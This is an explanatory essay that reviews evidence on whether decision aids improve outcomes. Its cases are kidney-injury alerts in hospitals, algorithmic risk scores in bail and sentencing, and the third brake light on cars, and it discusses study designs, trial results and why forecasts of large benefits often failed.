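UPMC, a hospital group based in Pittsburgh, introduced an alert for acute kidney injury in 14 hospitals in 2013. *Clinical Decision Support for In-Hospital AKI* (Al-Jaghbeer, Dealmeida and colleagues, 2017) compared 181,696 patients from the year before with 346,412 from the two years after. Among those with acute kidney injury, the share who died in hospital fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, an odds ratio of 0.91 (0.86 to 0.96). After adjusting for demographics and other illnesses, the odds ratio was 0.76 (0.70 to 0.83). Patients also had less dialysis and shorter stays.

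UPMC announced that the same improvement across the United States would save more than 17,000 lives a year. That figure is the 0.8-percentage-point fall in mortality multiplied by 2.2 million American patients, so it holds only if the alert caused the whole fall.

Patients without kidney injury offer an informal comparison. Their mortality went from 1.5% to 1.4%, which the Pittsburgh team described as no change. But that is a relative fall of about 7%, compared with 8% for patients with kidney injury, although rounding makes the 7% very rough. If care was improving by a similar proportion for everyone, the alert may have contributed little.

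### How better recording lowers the death rate

Like a sepsis alert, a kidney alert can lower the recorded death rate by adding mild cases to the count. It can also distort the comparison with patients who don't have the condition. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. Of these, 400 have severe kidney injury, and 20% of them die; 1,000 have mild injury, and 5% die; and 8,600 have none, and 1% die. Before the alert, staff recognise all the severe cases and 400 of the mild ones. The alert raises the number of mild cases they recognise to 800 but doesn't change how they treat anyone.

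| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with recorded kidney injury | 800 | 1,200 |
| Deaths among them | 100 (12.5%) | 120 (10.0%) |
| All other patients | 9,200 | 8,800 |
| Deaths among them | 116 (1.3%) | 96 (1.1%) |
| Total deaths | 216 | 216 |

Mortality falls by a fifth among patients with recorded kidney injury and also falls among the other patients, although the alert has saved nobody. Both rates fall because the 400 newly recognised patients are healthier than the average patient already recorded as having kidney injury, but sicker than the average patient without the diagnosis. Patients without the diagnosis are therefore an unreliable control group.

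Something similar may have happened in Pittsburgh. Kidney injury rose from 11.0% of patients before the alert to 12.8% after it. Based on the published rates, deaths among all patients, with or without kidney injury, fell from about 24.6 per 1,000 to 24.3, a drop of 0.3. If the alert had lowered mortality among patients with kidney injury by 0.8 points and nothing else had changed, the drop would have been about 1.0. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because the published rates are rounded and a real rise in kidney injury could have hidden one. Identifying cases from blood results instead of doctors' notes doesn't help much, since staff who order more creatinine tests will find more mild cases.

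A smaller before-after study, *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, reports that deaths within 30 days fell from 36.7% to 30.5%. The fall was statistically significant only for stage 1 injury, the mildest, and the researchers acknowledged that it might be partly because more of the patients in the later period had stage 1 injury.

The adjustment in the Pittsburgh study may have added to the problem. It lowered the odds ratio from 0.91 to 0.76, which suggests that the later patients appeared sicker in their records. If they really were sicker, the adjustment was right. But if staff had merely begun to record other illnesses more fully, the adjustment overstated the reduction in deaths.

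Other changes over time also make the effects of alerts hard to isolate. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, suggested that care in Pittsburgh might have been improving anyway, or that staff did better because they knew someone was studying them. Alerts also tend to arrive with other reforms. According to Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*, Britain's health service introduced its alerts as part of a programme with six strands of work, which also gave staff and patients guidance on preventing and managing kidney injury. A before-after study would attribute the effects of the whole programme to the alerts. Researchers still use this design. Alfieri, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Clinical Decision Support System*, compared patients in one intensive care unit before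 and after it introduced a kidney tool, with no control group.

### Two randomised trials

Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, has led much of the randomised research. His first trial, published in 2015, tested an alert at one hospital. Within 14 days, 7.7% of patients with the alert died, against 7.1% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. According to NephJC, doctors treated the two groups almost the same way.

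The second trial enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between 2018 and 2019. When staff opened the record of a patient with kidney injury, the software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to a visible or a hidden alert. Because enrolment depended on a blood result and came before any alert appeared, better recording could not make one group look healthier than the other.

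Doctors noticed the alerts. They recorded kidney injury in 70.0% of patients with a visible alert and 63.0% of control patients, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. But 21.3% of patients with visible alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the control group, a risk ratio of 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13). In each group, 8.9% died. Since the same doctors treated both groups, they might have learned from the alerts to spot kidney injury in control patients. Wilson and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the alert's effect changed during the trial, and it did not.

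The second trial and the Pittsburgh study contradict each other if we accept the adjusted Pittsburgh result. That result converts to a risk ratio for death of about 0.78. Dividing the trial's ratio by it gives 1.28, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.53, which chance does not readily explain. The unadjusted Pittsburgh result is compatible with the trial (1.08, interval 0.91 to 1.28). One study counted all deaths in hospital and the other only those within 14 days, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the gap. The conflict comes mostly from the adjustment, the part of the Pittsburgh analysis that changes in recording could affect most.

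### Deaths at two smaller hospitals

The second trial's overall result masked a higher death rate with alerts at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without them (8.6%). The risk ratio was 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31) after adjustment for how ill the patients were at enrolment. At the four teaching hospitals, the risk ratio was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

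Wilson first suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, which can build up in the lungs. His team tested whether the deaths could be explained by fluids, breathing rate, oxygen levels, drugs, specialist consultations, the number of other alerts doctors received, or the kind of clinician who received the message. None of these explained the deaths, but with only 92 deaths to analyse, the tests could have missed a real cause. "We don't have one clear culprit", Wilson told Medical Xpress in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). The remaining suggestions are that alerts distracted staff from more urgent problems, that smaller hospitals lacked safeguards against errors such as wrong drug doses, or that doctors felt they had to do something for fear of being sued.

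Chance deserves more weight as an explanation than it usually gets. Wilson and colleagues thought it unlikely because the difference in deaths at the two hospitals had a p-value of 0.003. They also pointed out that 8.6% of such patients had died there two years earlier, the same rate as in the control group. That suggests the control group's rate was normal, but the pattern would be the same if more patients in the alert group had died by chance.

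The team planned to compare hospitals, and made that plan before the alerts started at these two sites, which counts in favour of the finding. But they divided the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can form 15 pairs. A fairer test is whether the effect on deaths varied across all six hospitals more than expected by chance, and the p-value for that was 0.05. If the alert had the same effect everywhere, about one trial in 20 would show at least this much variation.

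The size of the effect is also hard to believe. To account for the whole difference, the alert would have had to cause about seven deaths per 100 patients at the two hospitals, yet across the trial it led doctors to order fluids for only about four more patients per 100. There was also no matching rise in dialysis or worsening kidney function, which would be strange if mistaken kidney treatment had caused the extra deaths. Wilson's team called the result "hypothesis generating", and that seems right. The harm may be real, and hospitals can't assume that an alert is safe, but the trial doesn't establish that alerts cause deaths in smaller hospitals.

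### Just above and just below the line

In October 2025, Xie and colleagues published a study of routine use that avoids most of the problems with before-after comparisons. Wales had introduced alerts in all its health boards, most of them triggered by a 50% rise in creatinine. A patient with a 49% rise is practically the same as one with a 51% rise, since blood tests vary randomly by more than that difference, but the patient with the 51% rise is much more likely to trigger an alert.

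This is a regression discontinuity design. The analyst fits one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, then measures the jump where they meet. Some patients below the threshold get an alert under a different rule, so the analyst divides by the jump in the share alerted:

effect of an alert = jump in outcome ÷ jump in share of patients alerted

For example, if the death rate jumped by 0.5 percentage points at the threshold and the share of patients with an alert jumped by 50 percentage points, the estimated effect would be one extra death per 100 patients with an alert.

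The team applied the method to 861,494 emergency hospital admissions between 2016 and 2021. Just below the threshold, 29.8% of patients died within a year. Alerts raised that figure by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.1 to 4.7. They increased the probability that hospitals coded the injury by 5.9 points, from a base of 16.1%, but had no detectable effect on peak creatinine or long stays. In one health board, the laboratory also telephoned the clinical team and directed them to a care checklist, but patients there did no better. As expected, the method showed no effect on new cancer diagnoses, or on outcomes in the years before Wales had alerts.

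The interval for deaths is too wide to exclude a fall as small as Pittsburgh's 0.8 points. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold and provides little evidence about those with severe injury. Even so, it supports the trials from outside a trial, and the team found no sign of the harm seen at the two American hospitals. The disagreement over kidney alerts therefore reflects the strength of the comparisons more than a difference between trials and routine use.

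### Alerts with advice attached

Wilson has since proposed a "Grand Unified Theory of Electronic Alerts", which Rethinking Clinical Trials summarises from his 2025 talk. An alert can't work if the doctor already knows about the problem, doesn't care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference. The alert in his 2021 trial was vulnerable to several of these failures. Doctors had recorded the injury in 63% of control patients without any prompt, and the message linked to a menu of tests but didn't identify which of the patient's drugs might be doing harm.

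Later trials added advice to the alerts, with mixed effects on what doctors did. In *Stepped-Wedge Trial of Decision Support for Acute Kidney Injury on Surgical Units*, James, Dixon and colleagues introduced alerts, staff training and a treatment menu in eight Canadian surgical units in random order. Staff used the menu for 43.5% of patients in units with electronic records and 14.0% in units with paper records, and treatment didn't measurably change. The injury got worse, or led to dialysis or death, in 16.0% of patients with the programme and 17.5% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.76 (0.53 to 1.08), so the trial doesn't exclude a sizeable benefit.

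*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert with a care bundle (a set of recommended steps) on 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but the patients' kidneys recovered no better. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016) describes a British stepped-wedge trial that combined alerts with an education programme and other measures, covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury at five hospitals. Patients went home sooner, but mortality did not change.

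Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) next tested more specific alerts, about potentially harmful drugs that the patient was taking, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. According to The Hospitalist, doctors in this trial of more than 5,000 patients stopped significantly more of those drugs, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup. That improvement calls for the same caution as the bad subgroup result in the 2021 trial.

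Advice from people has done no better. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* tested recommendations that a doctor and a pharmacist wrote for each patient and sent through the electronic record. In this trial of 4,003 patients at seven hospitals, the injury progressed, or led to dialysis or death, in 19.8% of the group with recommendations and 18.4% of the control group. A smaller Chicago trial, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, appeared in July 2026. It used a machine-learning score to identify high-risk patients before their creatinine rose, then sent a kidney specialist to see them. Pharmacy Times, in *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026), reports that 42% of the consultation group developed kidney injury, compared with 36% under usual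 care. With only 180 patients, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

The Chicago team blamed poor compliance, since doctors fully followed only 48% of the specialists' recommendations. In the seven-hospital trial, they followed 33.8%. But compliance can't be the whole explanation, because a trial with a similar figure succeeded. Zarbock, Ostermann and Forni (2025), in *A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury*, used a urine test to find high-risk patients after major surgery at 34 European hospitals. Patients assigned to a package of preventive care were less likely to develop moderate or severe kidney injury over the next 72 hours, although staff followed the full package for only 47% of them. Every patient in the trial had already tested as high-risk, so the trial measured the effect of the preventive care, not of the warning.

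## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. A simulation suggested that an algorithm deciding who stays in jail before trial could reduce crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. But the law leaves these decisions to judges, who override the scores about as freely as doctors ignored the recommendations in the kidney trials. Incarceration barely changed when Kentucky and Virginia introduced scores, and a randomised trial in Wisconsin found no effect on crime, missed hearings or days in jail.

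### From points to a recommendation

A pretrial score usually predicts whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. A recidivism score, which judges see at sentencing, predicts whether an offender will commit another crime after returning to the community. Most scores are weighted checklists. Developers look for facts in old records that correlated with the outcome, then assign points to each fact. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe a Virginia tool on which being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult adds 9.

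Virginia wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so its sentencing commission set the risk score cutoff to include the 25% with the lowest risk. For anyone below the cutoff, a probation officer or prosecutor ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet that goes to the judge. The points in the score come from data, but a state with a different policy target could use the same points and recommend diversion for twice as many people.

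The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures, has more evidence from controlled trials than any other pretrial score. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a hearing, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. Each county has its own rules for converting these into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision. The judge can follow, modify or ignore the recommendation.

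### The New York simulation

Most of the early evidence came from retrospective validation and simulation. A few studies examined what judges did with scores, but Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that these relied on observational data or on hypothetical cases in surveys. They describe their Wisconsin trial as the first to randomise a risk score in real court cases, although researchers had tested simpler bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier.

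Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known simulation in 2018, using bail cases from New York City. They compared judges' decisions with a rule of detaining the defendants whom an algorithm predicted to be riskiest. Stevenson and Doleac report that this rule could reduce crime by up to 24% with the same number of people in jail. A city could instead use the algorithm's ranking to jail far fewer people with no increase in crime.

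Both versions assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail. The gain could shrink or vanish if judges override the ranking when it differs most from their own view. The simulation also treats any departure from the ranking as a mistake, though a judge who spares a 19-year-old because of their age may know that young people reoffend more often.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

Bail data are also incomplete, because a court learns how people behave on release only if it releases them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Defendants who were denied bail were in jail, so only 0.01% of them failed to appear in court. A model trained on these records without correction would learn that the people judges considered too risky to release are the most likely to appear.

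Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of dealing with the missing outcomes: keeping the records as they are, assuming that every detained person would have missed a hearing, dropping detained people, giving more weight to released people who resembled them, and copying outcomes from the most similar released people. The choice of method affected the predictions, sometimes more than the choice of machine-learning model did. Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can check against the data.

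The same gap affects any simulation that releases people whom judges detained. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80 of them, and eight of the 80 (10%) miss a hearing. An analyst who assumes that the other 20 would behave the same way expects two more missed hearings if they are released. But if the judge detained those 20 because of something not in the records, and half of them would miss a hearing, the true number is ten.

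Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes for detained defendants by comparing judges. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient judges release some people similar to those whom strict judges detain, and their outcomes suggest what the detained people would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, extrapolate from judges with different release rates to estimate misconduct among detained defendants had they been released. This is much better than assuming that detained and released people are alike, but it still requires a guess about the people whom even the most lenient judges detain.

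### Kentucky and Virginia

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) explains that a 2011 Kentucky law changed the default from money bail to release without it, but let judges override the default. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, the first of the reform, tracked decisions over time and looked for changes when the law took effect, so it shares some of the weaknesses of a before-after comparison. She and Jennifer Doleac later wrote a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, whose summary appears in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state. Judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

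The Virginia study shows in more detail how this can happen. The state introduced its score for nonviolent offenders in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac first compared people on either side of the cutoff for diversion, using a regression discontinuity design like the Welsh kidney study's. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced sentences, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where it called for diversion.

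To test whether the tool reduced incarceration overall, which the comparison at the cutoff does not show, Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences, with defendants who weren't eligible for a score as the control group. They found no net change in incarceration or sentence length. Judges had evidently reacted to the absence of a recommendation too, becoming harsher with people who scored above the cutoff. The commission had intended the tool only to reduce sentences, but it moved punishment from low scorers to high scorers.

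The people going to prison were now riskier on average, which could still have reduced crime, but the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. The rise is statistically significant, but Stevenson and Doleac conclude only that there is no robust evidence of a fall. They also tested whether prison had made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, which might have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, and found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

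Part of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores, but courts have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, and compared it with what they did:

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
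|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The score therefore hurt young defendants, but judges' freedom to ignore it helped them a great deal. If judges are deliberately lenient with young people, some of the "errors" that an algorithm would correct in the New York simulation are decisions that the judges would defend.

Judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state as a whole, although the data can't rule out a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did increase in the courts that responded most to the score.

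Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Such a decline may be common. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) reviews the field studies and reports that pretrial scores often have a negligible effect on the number of people in jail, and that any reduction shrinks over time, sometimes within months. Evaluators who stop after the first few months could therefore report a success that does not last.

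Riley also interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial scores and found that pretrial officers, as well as judges, override them. The officers collect the information and calculate the score, and they sometimes adjust the inputs. Virginia's pretrial tool counts people as employed if they work 20 hours a week, and one officer did not care whether the job was on the books. Some defendants have no score because jail staff never arranged the interview. The score that reaches a judge may therefore be less accurate than the one researchers validated.

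### A recommendation without a new prediction

Kentucky's reform allows a cleaner test of why scores affect judges. Before June 2011, judges already saw each defendant's predicted risk but got no advice on what to do about it. After that date, the predictions stayed the same, but judges also received a recommendation against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation.

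The recommendation increased decisions without money bail by about 50%, or 10 to 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if a defendant commits a violent crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. New information can't explain the increase, since judges had no more of it than before.

Results from a second Virginia tool fit this theory. The state introduced a score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Among people convicted of rape, the probability of incarceration nevertheless fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences shortened by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they would feel safer giving a lenient sentence if they could point to a low score.

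Albright's estimate may be somewhat too high. If Kentucky judges reacted to a missing recommendation as Virginia judges did, they became stricter with high-risk defendants, the control group. That would have widened the gap between the groups by more than the increase in leniency. Albright tested the result against several such concerns and still found a sizeable effect.

A reform can have a large effect on bail decisions but little effect on incarceration. If an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points is a 50% increase, then 20% to 30% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail before the reform, and 30% to 45% did afterwards. Most still had to pay, despite the recommendation. Some of those who no longer had to pay would have paid and been released anyway, so the reform saved them money but did not keep them out of jail.

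The racial pattern also resembled Virginia's. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the court official deciding bail received the scores and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year's 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour. They found what they described as only suggestive evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

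*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results in January 2024. The score changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official did not. But 28% of all defendants in the group with scores were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

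Griffin and colleagues conclude that the score "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. In the first year's data, the difference in new crime was −0.7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −4.7 to 3.4. The full trial had more cases, so its interval must be narrower, but it could still include a small benefit or harm.

The Dane County trial is also the one in which Ben-Michael and Greiner found no gain in the accuracy of decisions. In their analysis, a decision counts as wrong if the official demands cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releases someone without cash who then offends. Nobody can observe the first kind of error. But random assignment means that both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well, so if more of them go free without cash, fewer of them can have faced unnecessary bail. The change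 in the error rate is therefore

change in errors = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and behaved)

where both terms are shares of all defendants, and "released" means released without cash bail. The court's records contain everything on the right-hand side.

For new crime in the first year, the share of defendants who were released and offended fell from 22.4% without the score to 21.3% with it, and the share who were released and did not offend rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Errors therefore fell by 1.7 percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 6. For missed hearings, errors rose by 0.8 points. One year of cases was not enough to rule out a meaningful improvement.

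Ben-Michael and Greiner also found that the score's recommendations, followed without human judgment, would have been less accurate than the officials' decisions for missed hearings and violent crime. Much of this gap comes from the county's cutoffs. The score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the officials required it for about 25% when they didn't see the score. Since only about 6% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, any rule that requires cash bail for 36% will be wrong about most of the people required to post it. A more lenient cutoff on the same scores could have been more accurate.

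### Why outcomes did not move

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the score did not predict behaviour well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores missed hearings only slightly more often than those with low scores. The score may have predicted better than this comparison suggests, because officials may have kept the riskiest people in jail longer, leaving them less time to miss a hearing.

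The second explanation is that bail rarely changes what defendants do. The team estimates that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of them, who would misbehave if released without cash bail but behave if they had to pay a small amount. Officials agreed with the score's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not. If the score changed about 6% of decisions and 5% of defendants respond to bail, the outcome would differ in about three cases per thousand, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

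*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is built into risk scores. A score predicts what will happen if the judge does nothing, but people with the same predicted risk can respond to bail in very different ways. Some would offend under either decision, so bail achieves nothing for them. For others it would prevent a crime, and for a few it could even cause one, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A judge can't distinguish between these people even with a perfectly accurate risk score.

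The trial may also have understated the score's influence, because the same officials decided cases in both groups and could have learned from the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can change the estimated effect on judges' decisions.

### A larger trial in Utah

In June 2026, Imai, Shin and colleagues reported data from a PSA trial with 9,855 defendants in four Utah counties. Utah judges decide on bail from paper files without a hearing, and the team obtained nearly everything that the judges saw. The judges were much harsher than the score recommended. In the group without scores, they imposed cash bail on 52.7% of all defendants when the score would have recommended release without it. In the group with scores, they did so for 46.1%.

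The published counts from the two trials allow a comparison of how often decisions matched the score's advice, whether or not the judge saw it:

| Advice | Matching decisions, score hidden | Matching decisions, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release without cash | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County: require cash | 43% | 52% |
| Utah: release without cash | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: do not release without cash | 85% | 84% |

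The score had the most influence where judges disagreed with it most, but even there it changed only a small share of decisions. In Dane County the increases in leniency and harshness cancelled out, and about 75% of defendants were released without cash bail in both groups. In Utah, where the score mostly recommended leniency, that share rose from 18.3% to 23.6%. This is the clearest randomised evidence that a score can increase release without cash bail, though defendants who don't have to post cash can still be held in jail because of another case or an immigration hold.

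The greater leniency in Utah did not clearly lead to more arrests for new crimes. By a rough calculation from the published shares, about 16% of defendants in the group without scores were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 17% in the group with scores. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the interval runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of just over two.

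### Judges who agree by coincidence

The Utah and Dane County figures help interpret a large study from New York. The city introduced a new version of its score in late 2019. The score uses eight factors, which came from an analysis of 1.6 million cases, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 bail decisions from 2021 to 2023. The score recommended unconditional release for 88% of defendants. Among cases with that recommendation, judges granted unconditional release in 83% of misdemeanours, but in only 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent ones.

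These percentages don't measure the score's influence. In Dane County, officials who had not seen the score still matched its advice to release in 85% of cases. New York judges could release most people charged with misdemeanours for their own reasons without looking at the score, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. The low figure for violent felonies is more informative, because it shows that judges kept to their own decisions where the score recommended otherwise. In violent felony cases, judges followed the advice to release for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The 17-point gap fell to 9 points after adjustment for charges, criminal history and other factors.

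Goh and colleagues regard most of this disagreement as error by the judges. Two validation studies support the score, and 90% of people who were recommended for release and released attended every hearing. But that figure leaves out the people whom judges detained despite the recommendation. If judges had good reasons to detain some of them, releasing everyone recommended for release would have lowered the attendance rate. New York law also lists many factors for judges to consider, some of which are not in the score.

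### The case for the defence

Supporters of risk scores argue that these studies tested weak policies. Most places give judges the score only as advice, so a small effect is better evidence about the policy than about the score. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who seldom do. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, with no difference in reoffending and smaller racial disparities in detention.

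This is good evidence that stricter judges could release more people safely. It is weaker evidence for the score, because a lenient judge will agree with most recommendations to release even without reading them. The comparison is therefore largely between lenient and strict judges, and the lenient ones might have released just as many people without the score.

Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so leniency can't affect the result. In a large mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better, apparently because they made good use of facts the algorithm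 lacked, such as a defendant's mental health.

This finding can be reconciled with Ben-Michael and Greiner's because the two studies measured different things. Dane County's recommendations did worse than the officials' decisions partly because they were harsher, and Angelova's method removes differences in harshness. The studies also involved different scores and courts. Together, they suggest that an algorithm can rank defendants better than most judges and still produce bad recommendations if the county chooses a bad cutoff.

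Other places did release more people after introducing a score. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* describes a study by the research organisation MDRC of more than 60,000 people in a North Carolina county that adopted the PSA in 2014. Courts used money bail less and released more people, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. But the county also trained its judges and changed other policies, and the study measured the combined effect of all these changes, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed.

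Arnold Ventures' *New data Ohio validates PSA impact* reported a second success, in Lucas County, Ohio, but now carries a notice that the research behind it "could not be reproduced". The foundation commissioned or cites a new analysis with more data, but the original claims had already been public for some time.

### Which claim failed

The defenders are right that the field studies did not refute the scores' accuracy. New York's score passed two validation studies. Virginia's explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, but it separated many higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones. The main exception is Dane County, where the evidence comes from a group that officials had already selected. The accuracy was modest from the start, and the scores' promoters could have said so more clearly.

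The forecast that accurate scores would produce much better decisions failed. It depended on judges following the scores, putting the prevention of crime and missed hearings above all other goals, and making decisions that affect those outcomes. Virginia's judges did not always follow the scores or put those goals first, and bail in Dane County seems to have had little effect on behaviour. The simpler design of the scores used in practice is a less likely explanation, because Stevenson and Doleac cite several studies in which short checklists predicted about as well as complex algorithms.

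Those who reply that judges should have had less freedom may be right about policy, but they are conceding that a simulation in which the algorithm decides can't predict what happens when a judge does. None of these field studies tested a binding score, so the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues projected for New York remain untested. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance in Virginia and found that the largest change would have been more young people in prison.

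## Third brake lights and home energy reports

Judges often disregarded risk scores, but two aids for the general public changed people's behaviour. The high-mounted third brake light prevents some rear-end crashes, and letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours' lead people to use slightly less. Both effects looked larger in early tests than in later data. The follow-up is unusually extensive, with ten years of American crash records for the brake light and 111 randomised trials for the letters.

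### A warning to the driver behind

The third brake light is a red lamp on the centre line of a car, usually above the two ordinary brake lights. It comes on when the driver brakes, and the driver behind decides how to respond. It sits close to where that driver is already looking, and nobody can mistake it for a turn signal. In tests with volunteers, it shortened reaction times by about a tenth of a second.

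The first large road test began in 1975 with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area, according to TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989). Some taxis had the lamp, and others had different light arrangements or standard lights. The researchers were most interested in "relevant" crashes, in which another vehicle hit the taxi from behind while the taxi was braking. Taxis with the lamp had 54% fewer of these per million miles than taxis with standard lights. Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1980) found a 53% reduction in a test of 5,400 telephone-company cars, half of which had the lamp. The cars covered 55 million miles in a year. *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems* (Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick, 1981) reported that New York taxis with the lamp had about half as many rear-end collisions as those without it.

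In about a third of rear impacts, the driver in front isn't braking, so the lamp can't help. A 54% reduction in relevant crashes is therefore a reduction of about 36% in all rear impacts, and the equivalent figures for the other two tests are 35% and 34%. Police reports seldom record whether the struck driver was braking, so the later evaluations used all rear impacts.

In 1983 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a third brake light on new cars from the 1986 model year. It forecast a 33% reduction in rear impacts.

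### From 35% to 4%

| Evaluation | Crashes counted | Reduction in all rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Three fleet tests, 1970s to 1981 | Every impact that drivers reported | 34% to 36% |
| NHTSA's first evaluation | Police-reported, summer 1986 | 15% |
| NHTSA's second evaluation | Police-reported, 1987 | 11.3% |
| NHTSA's final evaluation | Police-reported, 1987 | 8.5% |
| NHTSA's final evaluation | Police-reported, 1989 to 1995 | 4.3% |

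The final evaluation, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998), used police records from eight states. The intervals for its two figures are 6.1% to 10.9% and 2.9% to 5.8%. An independent study, *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996), supports the lower range. It used insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 and found 5% fewer rear-end collisions.

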